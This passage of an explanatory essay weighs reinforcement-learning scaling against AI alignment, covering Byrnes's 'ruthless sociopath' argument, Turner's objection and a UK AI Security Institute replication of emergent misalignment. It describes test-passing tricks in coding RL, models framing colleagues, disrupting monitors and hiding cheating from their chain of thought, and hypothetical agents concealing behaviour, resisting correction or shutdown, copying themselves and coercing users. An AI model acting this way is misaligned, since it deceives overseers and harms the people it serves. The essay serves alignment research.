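In one of their comparisons, B was about 2. With that value, a run that uses M of computation gets 50% of the possible gain, 2M gets 80%, 4M gets 94% and 8M gets 98%. Most of the benefit therefore comes within a fairly narrow range, after which doubling the computation adds very little. The curves also predicted later results well. When the researchers fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights, the next 50,000 followed it closely.

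However, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 under an ordinary recipe, and letting the model write longer solutions also raised it. A much larger pretrained model had a far higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL computation. RL therefore had a larger effect on the model that started with more ability, which supports the view that RL and pretraining depend on each other.

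These curves suggest that developers can't keep improving a model just by running the same RL for longer. They don't show that RL in general is about to level off, because each curve describes one model training on one set of problems, and a developer who reaches the ceiling can get harder problems or start from a better model. The curves also measure success on a single attempt, so a rising curve could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or that it more reliably solves those it already could.

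Developers have very quickly increased the computation they use for RL, from a low base. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Companies seldom publish the share of computation that goes to RL. In July 2026 Byrnes passed on an estimate of 20% for leading models, which was partly inferred from what public statements implied, and said that for all he knew the share was over half.

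Such jumps can't go on for long. Suppose RL uses 3.75% as much computation as pretraining, as it did for R1-Zero. If a developer multiplies RL computation by ten and leaves pretraining alone, RL's share rises from 3.6% to 27%, and the total grows by only a third. Another tenfold increase raises the share to 79% and multiplies the total by about 3.5. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Part of the rapid progress since late 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain from moving computation into a neglected stage of training. If so, progress from RL should slow within a few years, unless developers find ways for models to learn more from each attempt.

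### Tasks that no program can check

All these results come from tasks with automatic checks. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate effectively. But they say scaling up RL remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where they have no reliable checker. When they used a learned model of human preferences as the reward, R1 began to exploit that model's flaws, so they added this reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of RL.

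R1's intermediate versions show how unevenly the gains spread. One stage of training consisted mainly of RL on reasoning tasks. It raised the model's AIME score from 59% to 74%, but its score on one test of how much people would like its answers rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and its score on another fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The larger improvements on those tests came later, when DeepSeek trained on general examples and rewarded predicted preferences directly. (Those tests also use a language model as the judge, so part of that improvement may reflect what such judges like.)

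Slow checks are a problem too. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering in R1 because running the tests took too long. Developers have since dealt with this by running thousands of software environments in parallel, but physical experiments are much harder to run that way. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken a week in a laboratory, training would have taken about 102 years, even with 1,000 attempts running at a time.

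It is also unclear whether a checker is enough when people have written little about a subject. Language models are strongest in fields like programming, where they have plenty of human examples and automatic tests. The experience-first path would require mastering fields far from anything people have thought about, and Byrnes says he hasn't seen RLVR do this, even with a perfect checker.

### How the results bear on the three paths

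The evidence from small and medium-sized models fits the language-model path best. RLVR mostly makes a pretrained model's existing abilities reliable, and how far it can take a model depends heavily on the model it starts from. If that also holds at the frontier, better pretraining will remain the main way to get much stronger systems, and RL will be a valuable finishing stage.

The mixed path remains likely because gains could build up over successive training runs, which no single run can test. Once RL has made a rare solution common, the model can use it as a step towards problems that were previously out of reach. The developer can then train the next model to imitate those solutions and run RL again on harder problems. Each round might add only what the previous model could already do once in a thousand attempts, yet many rounds could take the models a long way from human text. The losses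 that Wu's team measured are the main threat to this process, because a model that forgets unusual solutions has fewer to build on. Developers could test whether gains build up by comparing the pass@k of several generations of models with that of the original model.

Every model in these experiments started with pretraining, so the experiments don't test the experience-first path. The information argument does count against one version of that path, in which an agent with random weights learns only from occasional rewards. It would have to learn everything that pretraining provides from the reward signal, which for R1-Zero amounted to less than a megabyte. But Silver and Sutton have in mind an agent that also tries to predict what it will see and hear next. Such an agent can learn from every moment of its experience, much as a language model learns from every token, and needs the reward only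 to decide what to aim for. Whether Ineffable Intelligence can do without human data therefore depends less on the results of RLVR than on how well its agents can learn a model of their world.

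## Whether more reinforcement learning changes the alignment problem

A hedge is worth funding only if the mixed or experience-first path would bring problems that research on language models leaves unsolved. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that agents trained mainly on reward would bring a very serious one. He agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is heading, but thinks their plan for steering such agents would make them like human sociopaths, who cooperate only while it serves their goals and don't care whether people live or die.

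### What imitation passes on and reward doesn't

Pretraining turns the text a model observes directly into behaviour. When the word "sorry" appears in a text, for example, the model becomes more likely to write "sorry" in the same context. Because people wrote the text, the model picks up their habits, including most people's reluctance to hurt others. Byrnes therefore counts a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that the kindness is genuine, with caveats such as the strange behaviour that unusual prompts can cause.

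An agent that learns only from reward can watch people and learn what their actions lead to without adopting their goals. In Byrnes's example, it sees a man queue and get ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that nobody objects, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already has a use for ice cream. It could likewise learn that people hate being lied to, and then either avoid lying or lie more carefully. Working out what people think need not make it care about them, just as hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking and still kill them.

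Byrnes believes that human brains learn by RL too, so he has to explain why most people aren't sociopaths. He thinks evolution gave people innate rewards for things like being liked and fitting in. For example, a teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and lose interest if someone she despises does it. Nobody knows how this part of the brain's reward function works. Byrnes is trying to find out, and he thinks it responds partly to what a person is thinking. That would make it very different from a reward based on heart rates or exam results.

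Byrnes gives a more general version of the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). An ASI (artificial superintelligence) that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. He sees only two explanations that are plausible in practice. Either the AI is imitating people who knew what to do, or it is searching for actions that lead to some outcome. A search finds whatever actions score well, including ones its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. A penalty for lying, for example, will in practice apply only to the lies that somebody detects.

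Sutton is less worried. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether people's fear of AI systems that "don't even exist yet" comes from the systems or from the people. Byrnes replies that in their own paper, Silver and Sutton predict a great deal about such systems from how the algorithms work. He also thinks cooperation lasts only until one side can gain more another way. For example, Europeans could have profited from fair trade with Native Americans, but many found that they could profit more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

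None of this shows that an agent that pursues outcomes must be ruthless, since people pursue outcomes too and not all of them are ruthless. Byrnes thinks some reward function would probably produce an agent both highly capable and compassionate. He claims only that nobody knows how to write it, and Silver and Sutton could refute that by proposing one that works.

### What happens when an agent improves someone's fitness

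Silver and Sutton propose building a fitness agent's reward from measurements such as the user's steps and sleep, then adjusting that reward based on the user's feedback. They call this bi-level optimisation because the system optimises the feedback at the top level and the measurements at the lower level.

A stripped-down version has only two signals:

reward = a × (steps ÷ 10,000) + b × (hours of sleep ÷ 8)

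The agent chooses its actions to raise this number, while the user's feedback slowly changes the weights a and b. Suppose both weights start at 1. If the user walks 10,000 steps and sleeps for eight hours, the agent earns 2. But Byrnes points out that the agent could attach her step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker then registers 200,000 steps a day and she still sleeps for eight hours, the agent earns 21.

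The user complains, and the system cuts a to 0.01. A day with the shaker still earns a reward of 1.2, compared with 1.01 for a day without it. The incentive to use the shaker disappears only when a reaches zero, and then the agent has no reason to encourage walking. The agent can also exploit the sleep measure, since drugging the user into sleeping for 16 hours doubles that part of its reward. A more powerful agent might force her to exercise constantly by threatening to kill her, and stop her from switching it off.

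Steps are a poor goal even when the tracker works. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. The user wants to be healthy and believes walking will help. If she injures a knee, she will stop walking, but an agent rewarded for her steps will still try to get her to walk.

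Byrnes imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights instead of two, and calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that if every setting of the weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, a sophisticated method of choosing among them doesn't help.

Byrnes admits that he is guessing at the details of a vague proposal, and his version may be too simple. The neural network that Silver and Sutton suggest would also take the agent's interactions with the user as input, so it could in principle learn to give no reward for steps faked with a paint shaker, or for exercise the user never agreed to. Byrnes hasn't shown that every such network would be unsafe.

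The network would have to learn this from limited feedback, while training would reward the agent for exploiting the network's mistakes. DeepSeek had this problem on a small scale when R1 began to exploit a learned model of human preferences. Silver and Sutton haven't published a reason to expect their network to hold up better against a much stronger agent.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also mentions treating the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. The agent could then do well by making the user healthier, but also by deceiving or threatening her into reporting satisfaction. Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent might respond to people's signals of distress and happiness. Byrnes answers that it could learn to force people to give the right signals.

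### Correcting the reward as problems appear

Silver and Sutton say that people can often correct a bad reward function by trial and error, and they don't claim that anyone will get it right at the outset. If an agent's job were to make paperclips, for example, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system.

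"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) concedes that adjusting an agent's reward function in response to human feedback doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. It also acknowledges that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. The paper does identify one natural safeguard, since real-world experiments take time and would slow an AI's attempts to improve itself.

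Byrnes agrees that correction works now. When an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to go in circles collecting points without finishing the race, programmers could respond by changing the reward or the game and training again. He expects this method to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for quite a while, then to fail abruptly once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle to plan around. An agent that thinks its programmers may shut it down could hide what it is doing or copy itself to another computer.

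An agent may get more reward by hiding unwanted behaviour than by acting openly. Suppose the behaviour earns 10 units of reward a day, and the agent's programmers would stop it within three days of noticing. The agent would earn up to 30 units by acting openly but 3,650 by hiding the behaviour for a year, so it could put a lot of effort into concealment and still gain. Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would remove most of this motive, but it would also prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as one of the main advantages of their approach.

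The calculation assumes that the agent judges a future correction by its current goals. Byrnes defends this assumption with the example of addictive drugs. The brain's reward function would respond strongly to such a drug, but people who have never taken it decide whether to try it using the values they have already learned, and many refuse. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their future rewards will match their present values. An RL agent's value function could likewise lead the agent to resist a new reward function before the new rewards could change that value function.

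Before stronger agents try to deceive people, weaker ones would presumably try and fail, which should warn developers. Byrnes expects developers to respond by training away the deception they can see and then conclude that they have solved the problem. This prediction is about companies rather than algorithms, and companies may be more careful than he expects.

Another objection, from one of Byrnes's readers, was that specification gaming makes AI less useful as well as less safe, because nobody wants an AI researcher that writes convincing papers with false results. Companies might therefore have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes replied that they could avoid this by withholding the reward until they were sure the work had succeeded. An agent told to earn $1 billion, for instance, would get its reward only after the money had been in the bank for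 some time. This would be enough to build profitable agents, if the agents could learn from very infrequent rewards.

He doesn't think it would work for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct. An agent rewarded for convincing them would learn to be convincing, whether or not it was right. Another reader argued that if specification gaming holds AI back before it can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in a solution. If it becomes unmanageable only long after that point, AI systems may have had time to help with alignment. The danger is that AI learns to automate capabilities research before its alignment work can be trusted. That risk depends largely on how much harder alignment research is to check than other research, which nobody has measured.

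### Turner's objection to the idea of a reward maximiser

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who did his PhD on the theory of RL, thinks much of the alarm about RL comes from misunderstanding what reward does. In the training methods he analyses, reward is only a number that determines which of the agent's computations become stronger, but many people picture it as something the agent receives and wants more of.

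Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to this success, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. Later the robot works out what the button does. In Turner's view, the robot still has no particular reason to press the button and some reason not to, because pressing it repeatedly would turn the robot into something that no longer put rubbish away.

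He therefore predicts that RL won't by itself produce a "reward optimiser", which he defines as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He agrees that specification gaming is common, such as writing the expected test answers straight into a program, but he distinguishes it from reward optimisation. He also cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards tampering with its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

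Turner has since revised part of his argument. The robot in his example knew nothing about reward at the start, so training had no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model has already read about reward, and about fictional AIs obsessed with it, before RL begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it without some special cause. In this respect, starting from human text makes the alignment problem slightly worse.

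Others dispute how widely Turner's argument applies. The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner's analysis fits methods like GRPO best, because they adjust the model's behaviour directly. A system that plans by searching possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward looks much more like a reward maximiser. Turner thinks his main lessons apply to many such systems, but Silver and Sutton's agents would plan with a learned model of the world, so they are closer to the disputed cases.

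Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks an agent that gets reward when someone presses a button on the wall would probably come to want the button pressed, and might seize it, but wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind it. But he says it makes little difference whether an agent pursues the reward itself or something that has usually come just before it, because neither goal involves caring about people.

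For example, even if Turner's robot cares only about putting rubbish away and never touches the button, nothing in its training has given it a reason to care about the person who presses it. Turner's argument rules out one way for RL to go wrong, but concern for people would still need a source. An agent that began as a language model might already have that concern.

### Whether a pretrained character can last

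Some researchers think the stages after pretraining mostly select among characters a model has already learned from text. If they are right, RL could make a language model much better at achieving goals while leaving its character largely intact. One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* made this case against Byrnes, arguing that people pursue long-term goals without being ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough might learn to do the same. RL would then strengthen a fairly decent way of pursuing goals.

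Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world and invent new sciences, as humanity did. Some process must select which of their ideas to keep. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, he thinks errors will build up until the whole process goes wrong. If they keep what works, results will gradually replace human text as the source of their behaviour.

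The original text could lose its influence quickly even if each round of learning removed only a little. If each round preserved 95% of that influence, about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) would remain after 50 rounds.

But a model's character may not wear away like that, because it would affect which problems the model worked on and which solutions it was willing to try. Each round of training could therefore reinforce the character, much as people have kept up customs through centuries of technological change. Byrnes hasn't ruled this out. However, ordinary RL doesn't protect a character that gets in the way of reward. In the discussion of Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), one reader calls this source of safety a pretraining anchor and says they are less comforted by it.

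How fast RL wears down a pretrained character is something researchers can measure, at least in the language models they have now.

### What language models learn when they learn to cheat

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic researchers used RL to train models on the company's own coding tasks, some of which had loopholes (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment.

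Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's full training process, so it was unclear whether this would happen in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two of GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI released.

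The models worked on programming-contest problems and earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for setting out their reasoning in the right format. The researchers deliberately left three ways to cheat. A model could return an object that compares as equal to any correct answer, end the program with a success signal before the tests finished, or add a file that changed how the testing tool worked.

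Models learned about these tricks in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In the other version, the model trained on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers about the tricks and got no hints during RL. Anthropic had used both designs.

In the prompted version, all four models learned to cheat at most of the training settings, despite the instruction. Models that had read the documents knew about the tricks before RL but almost never used them without encouragement. During RL, both of the Olmo models that had read the documents learned to cheat, and neither of the GPT-OSS models did.

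Golechha and colleagues then ran six tests that had nothing to do with cheating on code. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers and counted only clear malice, power-seeking or deliberate harm. These are some of the worst prompted runs, and all the document runs in which a model learned to cheat:

| Model | How it learned of the tricks | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
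|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion weights | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo, 32 billion | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo, 7 billion, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

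The misbehaviour was very uneven. In the worst run in the table, framing a colleague accounted for about 85% of the average score. When the researchers accidentally combined the prompt with the documents, one small Olmo model framed a colleague 71% of the time, but the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

Some of these models might have changed for reasons unrelated to cheating, so Golechha and colleagues trained others in the same way with the loopholes closed. Most of the prompted models that cheated did worse than these controls on the colleague and monitor tests. Among the models trained on documents, the increase in misbehaviour was clear for the larger Olmo but less certain for the smaller one, because it drifted slightly that way even when it couldn't cheat.

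#### What the results mean for each argument

Byrnes can cite the prompted runs as evidence. In those runs, a fairly modest amount of RL overrode both the models' human habits from pretraining and a direct instruction not to cheat. He would expect this from training that strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

The results are also consistent with Turner's view, since the models could have exploited the tests without valuing reward for its own sake. But the experiment wasn't designed to find out what the models valued, so it can't confirm his view either.

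The framing of colleagues is harder to explain by reward alone, because nothing in training rewarded it. One plausible explanation is that cheating is associated with other wrongdoing in human writing, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like a character who would frame someone. If so, the misbehaviour came from pretraining and RL only brought it out. Two other results fit this explanation. The documents alone made the larger model in each family more misaligned before any RL, which Anthropic hadn't found with its own model. And when the researchers trained the larger Olmo to imitate insecure code, with no RL, its average score rose by about 4 percentage points.

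A pretrained character can therefore make RL either more or less dangerous. People who expect the character to persist are partly right, since most of the cheating models behaved acceptably on most tests. However, the measured rates of misbehavior may be too low, because a misaligned Olmo model behaved better when its instructions hinted that it was being tested. The hint improved its behavior more than asking it to act well did, though that comparison involved only two models and small samples, and the researchers aren't confident in it.

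#### Preventing the spread

Closing the loopholes is the most direct remedy, but developers can't close ones they don't know about. Anthropic also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during RL that cheating is acceptable, in the hope that it won't come to see itself as a wrongdoer when it cheats. Golechha and colleagues tried six sets of instructions on the smaller Olmo, ranging from requests to cheat to orders not to. The model learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. The instructions had some effect on its wider behaviour, but the results were less clear than Anthropic's.

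One possible reason is that this comparison used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the starting model, and the researchers later found signs that models became more misaligned without the penalty. It is too early to treat inoculation as a dependable fix for models other than Anthropic's.

#### Reasoning that hides the cheating

The KL penalty unexpectedly made models more likely to leave their cheating out of their written reasoning. In several runs, a model worked honestly on the problem in its reasoning and then submitted a cheat that the reasoning never mentioned. Two runs of the smaller Olmo were identical except that one had no penalty and the other had a penalty of 0.02. The model cheated at similar rates in both, but hid it substantially more often with the penalty. A pair of runs with the larger Olmo showed the same pattern. In all of these runs, the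 model was instructed to keep its reasoning faithful to its answer.

The model that stayed closer to its starting point was not more honest, perhaps because the penalty for moving away adds up over every token. Changing pages of reasoning therefore incurs a larger penalty than changing a few lines of code at the end, so training could change the answer while leaving the reasoning looking as it did before. Golechha and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have memorised the trick and no longer needed to reason about it, which might also explain why it became less misaligned. They stress that they ran too few comparisons to be sure the penalty was the cause.

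Either way, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating. Byrnes has treated readable reasoning as a sign that RL hasn't changed models very much. These runs suggest that reasoning can stay readable despite a very important change in behaviour.

### How much this says about each path

The models in these experiments followed the mixed path on a small scale, starting with human text and then learning new behaviour from reward. The experiments show that RL can teach such a model to do something it was told not to do, that the damage can spread to unrelated behaviour, and that the model's reasoning may conceal it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, but such incidents don't show how much of the behaviour came from RL rather than from pretraining or the task.

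On the mixed path, though, RL would supply most of a system's new capability, across many kinds of work and perhaps for years. The Security Institute's models were trained with much less RL, all of it on programming problems. A more informative experiment would train several copies of one pretrained model on increasing amounts of varied RL, then give them all the same unrelated tests. If misbehaviour grew steadily with the amount of RL, Byrnes's worry would apply to the mixed path. If it levelled off early, that would suggest the character a model learns in pretraining is more durable than he thinks.

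None of these results carries over easily to the experience-first path. An agent that had never learned from human text would have no human character for RL to preserve or corrupt, and no reason to associate cheating on a test with framing a colleague. It might not reason in words, which would leave researchers no written reasoning to read. Most existing tests are also scenarios written in English, which the agent might not understand.

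The closest evidence comes from older RL agents and from people. Agents like the one in the boat race often exploited flaws in their rewards, but they were too simple to care about anyone or to deceive anyone on purpose. People are the only highly capable learners known to have acquired concern for others without first being trained to predict text, and nobody can yet write down the reward function that made this possible. Byrnes's case about this path is therefore still mostly an argument from how the algorithms work. It is convincing on the narrow point that a reward based on a person's steps and sleep gives an agent no reason to value that person. His further prediction, that such agents would eventually kill everyone, also requires them to become capable enough to defeat every attempt to contain them.

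Companies on the experience-first path could test the narrow point long before then. They could train an agent from scratch in a simulated world with other creatures, reward it only for its own results, and then give it a chance to gain by harming them. If it usually held back even when no creature could retaliate, Byrnes would have to explain where its restraint came from.

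## Where alignment effort goes now and how much of it would carry over

Few alignment researchers are preparing for agents that learn mainly from reward, although nobody has shown how to give such an agent a reason to care about people. This gap matters less if research on language models would also work on those agents, because funders wouldn't need to pay for separate research to get the same protection. Methods that need an AI to read and write human language would lose most of their value for agents that learn mainly from reward, while those that study the AI as a network, or as an agent choosing actions, would probably keep more of it.

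### How many people work on what

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed count. It sorts a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas and estimates how many full-time equivalents work on most of them. The biggest group, at over 500, adjusts pretrained models to behave better and consists mostly of post-training teams at AI companies. Another 14 agendas cover interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, with estimates totaling 384 to 934 people. What Arb calls RL safety has 20 to 70, and brain-like AGI safety, Byrnes's field, has one to five.

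Adding these numbers gives too high a total, because Arb counts people under every agenda they work on. For example, it lists the same ten researchers under two of the interpretability agendas. Its staff estimates for everything except evaluation add up to about 1,300 to 2,700 people, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole technical field at about 600, twice its figure for 2022.

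The lower total isn't reliable either. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it left out dozens of organisations that do some safety work. Arb's team spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Both counts are also about a year old, and Arb's *Methodology* for the review estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year.

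Together, RL safety and brain-like AGI safety have 21 to 75 people, or between 1% and 13% of the field, depending on which of these totals is right. This may overstate how many people are preparing for a return to reinforcement learning from experience, because at least two of the 11 papers that Arb lists under RL safety are about language models. But a few dozen theorists study agents in general and would not appear in either group.

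Figures for money are less reliable. Byrnes cites a tally of about $150 million a year spent on AGI safety through 2024, including the companies' own safety teams. He thinks almost all of it goes to language models and governance, and that technical alignment work unrelated to language models gets well under 1%, or less than $1.5 million. That share looks too low if it is meant to include RL safety and theory, since employing 20 people at an average of $100,000 would cost $2 million. It is more plausible as an estimate for research like his own. The total also depends on what counts as safety research. Byrnes says some people would include everything Anthropic spends, which he puts at $5 billion a year and rising.

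Arb names the funders of most agendas but didn't collect funding figures. The few sums it gives include more than $1 million for emergent misalignment and $289,000 for work at the Center for AI Safety on models' values. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, appears as a funder of at least 17 agendas (it also paid for Arb's review). Most of these agendas concern language models, but some cover RL safety and several kinds of theory. The field's best-known philanthropic funder therefore already pays for some work that could serve as a hedge, though it is unclear how much it spends on that work.

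A funding call can mention RL and still be mostly about language models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* as a research area in its funding programme, the Alignment Project. On a rough reading, five of the area's seven parts concern problems of language models, such as debates between models or the reward models used in post-training, while the other two would apply even to an agent that had never been trained on text. UK AISI's own research has a similar focus, since two of the three alignment papers on its research page mention language models in their titles.

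### How work on language models could help with other AI

This research could still reduce the danger in two ways if the first AI capable of taking control from people is not a language model. Researchers could apply the same methods to the new system, or use well-behaved language models to help build it and watch over it.

The case for applying the same methods is better than it first looks, because a good experiment's question and method can both stay useful after researchers move on from the model they first tested. Once someone has worked out how to test whether cheating on one task spreads to others, repeating the test on a different kind of AI may take a coding assistant a few days. Working on language models also teaches people how to study AI, and they can later apply that training to other kinds of systems.

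This reasoning assumes that the new system is at most moderately stronger than today's models and that people can train it to do particular things. The first assumption matters because methods that work on today's models may fail on a vastly superhuman system, whatever its design. The second is easy to accept for a system that starts as a language model. It's less obvious for an agent that has spent years pursuing a reward in a simulated world, because its engineers might not know how to train it to do much besides pursue that reward.

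Even a company like Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to train its agent without human text, could use language models to write its code, build its simulated worlds and check what the agent does. A misaligned model could sabotage the safety work or pass its own goals on to the new agent. A careless one could claim to have solved an alignment problem that it hadn't. Making language models trustworthy on work that is hard to check would therefore be valuable whichever path AI development takes.

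How much this helps depends on whether the language models are good enough when the new agent arrives. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would overtake them quickly, they may be unable to interpret its behavior. More capable and reliable assistants would also help companies build the dangerous system sooner, although that objection applies to a lot of other alignment research too.

None of this settles where the next researcher should work, because the argument for transfer doesn't cover how much good she could do on a different project. Even if her project on language models would keep half its value on another path, she might do more good with one designed for that path, especially if only a handful of people are working on it.

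### Tests of behaviour and deliberately misaligned models

Behavioural evaluations test what an AI can do and tends to do, without looking inside it. The web edition of Arb's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on long autonomous tasks and 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation. In principle, an evaluator can give the same test to any system and reuse tools such as Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for auditing models automatically.

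On the mixed path this is mostly right, but models that learn during use would need to be tested more often. Cursor releases updates to its coding model as often as every five hours. At that rate, a model would change 33 times during a week-long evaluation. Evaluators would need quick tests for every update, slower tests at intervals, and a way to tell when a model had changed enough to need the slower tests again.

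On the experience-first path, evaluators could not reuse most of their tests unchanged, because those tests are written in English. The software for running tests would carry over, as would what evaluators have learned from designing them.

A subtler problem is that a test can still run but no longer measure the same thing. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. It works because, in text written by people, flatterers' answers go together with flattering behaviour. An agent with a different training history might give the same answers and behave quite differently. Evaluators would have to check each test against actual behaviour again before trusting it, which is slow for dangerous behaviour because they can't let it happen just to check the test.

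Researchers also build misaligned models on purpose, to find out whether their methods can detect or correct them. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice of biology. UK AISI lists five ways to make one:

- hostile instructions in the prompt
- altering the network's internal activity
- reinforcement learning
- poisoned training data
- training environments that encourage bad behaviour

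Only the first clearly requires an agent that can read. Poisoning worked on the Olmo models through invented articles. An agent without language couldn't understand those, but engineers could poison its experience instead. Environments with loopholes carry over best, since any agent that writes code could attempt the same programming problems.

Researchers made these models misaligned artificially, so they may not resemble an AI that became misaligned by itself. The mismatch could be worse for another kind of system, because an agent without a language model's human associations might go wrong in some way that nobody thought to build. Repeating the cheating experiments on such an agent would still be worthwhile, because it would show whether misbehaviour spreads without those associations.

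### Looking inside the network

Interpretability has the most people after post-training, and its carry-over is the hardest to judge. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's activity as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of numbers passing through one layer of the network. Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is currently active. Training penalises activity, so most of the fs end up at zero. If 50 out of 10,000 features are active, a researcher only has to interpret those 50.

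The formula doesn't refer to words, so it should work on any network whose activity breaks down in this way. There is some reason to expect that a capable agent's activity would, because any one task uses only a small part of what it has learned. Naming the features is harder. In a language model, a researcher reads the passages that activate a feature and may notice that they are all apologies. With an agent from a simulated world, she would look for what the situations that activate the feature have in common, and she can succeed only if the agent's concept is fairly close to one of her own.

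Some researchers think networks that learn about the same world may arrive at similar internal representations. If they're right, engineers could train a language model to translate another agent's internal activity into English. Karvonen, Chua and others have already trained language models to explain activity inside language models. Translating the activity of an agent that never learned any language would be a much harder test of the idea.

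A few people have studied agents of this kind. Arb Research lists work by Bush and colleagues on how planning emerges in an agent trained by RL, and a study that searched a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, for its value function and its model of what each move does. Another project extracted concepts from AlphaZero to teach to people. These studies matter here because Silver and Sutton expect future agents to plan with a learned world model and a value function. If researchers could find the value function of a powerful agent, they could see which outcomes it rated highly without asking the agent.

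However, Sokoban and chess have simple rules that the researchers already knew, so they could check whether a proposed interpretation made sense. They would have no such check for an agent that had invented its own branch of materials science. The networks were also tiny compared with a frontier language model.

On the mixed path, most of the tools would run without changes because the system would still be a language model underneath, but labels would go out of date as the weights changed. About 10 to 30 people work on model diffing, which compares a network before and after further training. It would probably become more useful, since a continually learning system would produce a new version to compare every few hours.

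Research that would mostly carry over is still of limited use if the method achieves little. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported negative results from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and they made that work a lower priority.

### Methods that depend on language

Honesty training is meant to make a model report truthfully what it did and why. In one version, the model finishes its task and then confesses to any shortcuts in a final message. Lie detectors use the network's internal activity to spot false statements, often with a simple classifier trained on examples of both true and false ones. On the mixed path, both methods should keep working as long as the system reports in words, though RL might teach it to conceal things it used to admit. An agent that makes no statements can't confess, and it gives a lie detector nothing to learn from. The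 nearest equivalent would be to check whether the agent tampers with sensors that people rely on, which is a different kind of experiment.

Reading a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, depends even more on language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that people can block the action or look at it more closely. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the paper's lead author, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, says this is possible because current models can't do difficult reasoning without writing some of it down, and they find it hard to keep information out of what they write even when told to.

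Korbak regards it as luck that today's models reason in readable text. Ten years ago, he says, people expected agents to come from networks that reasoned in long lists of numbers, which would have left researchers only the agents' behaviour to study. That is a fair description of the experience-first path, so almost none of the work on chain-of-thought monitoring would carry over to it.

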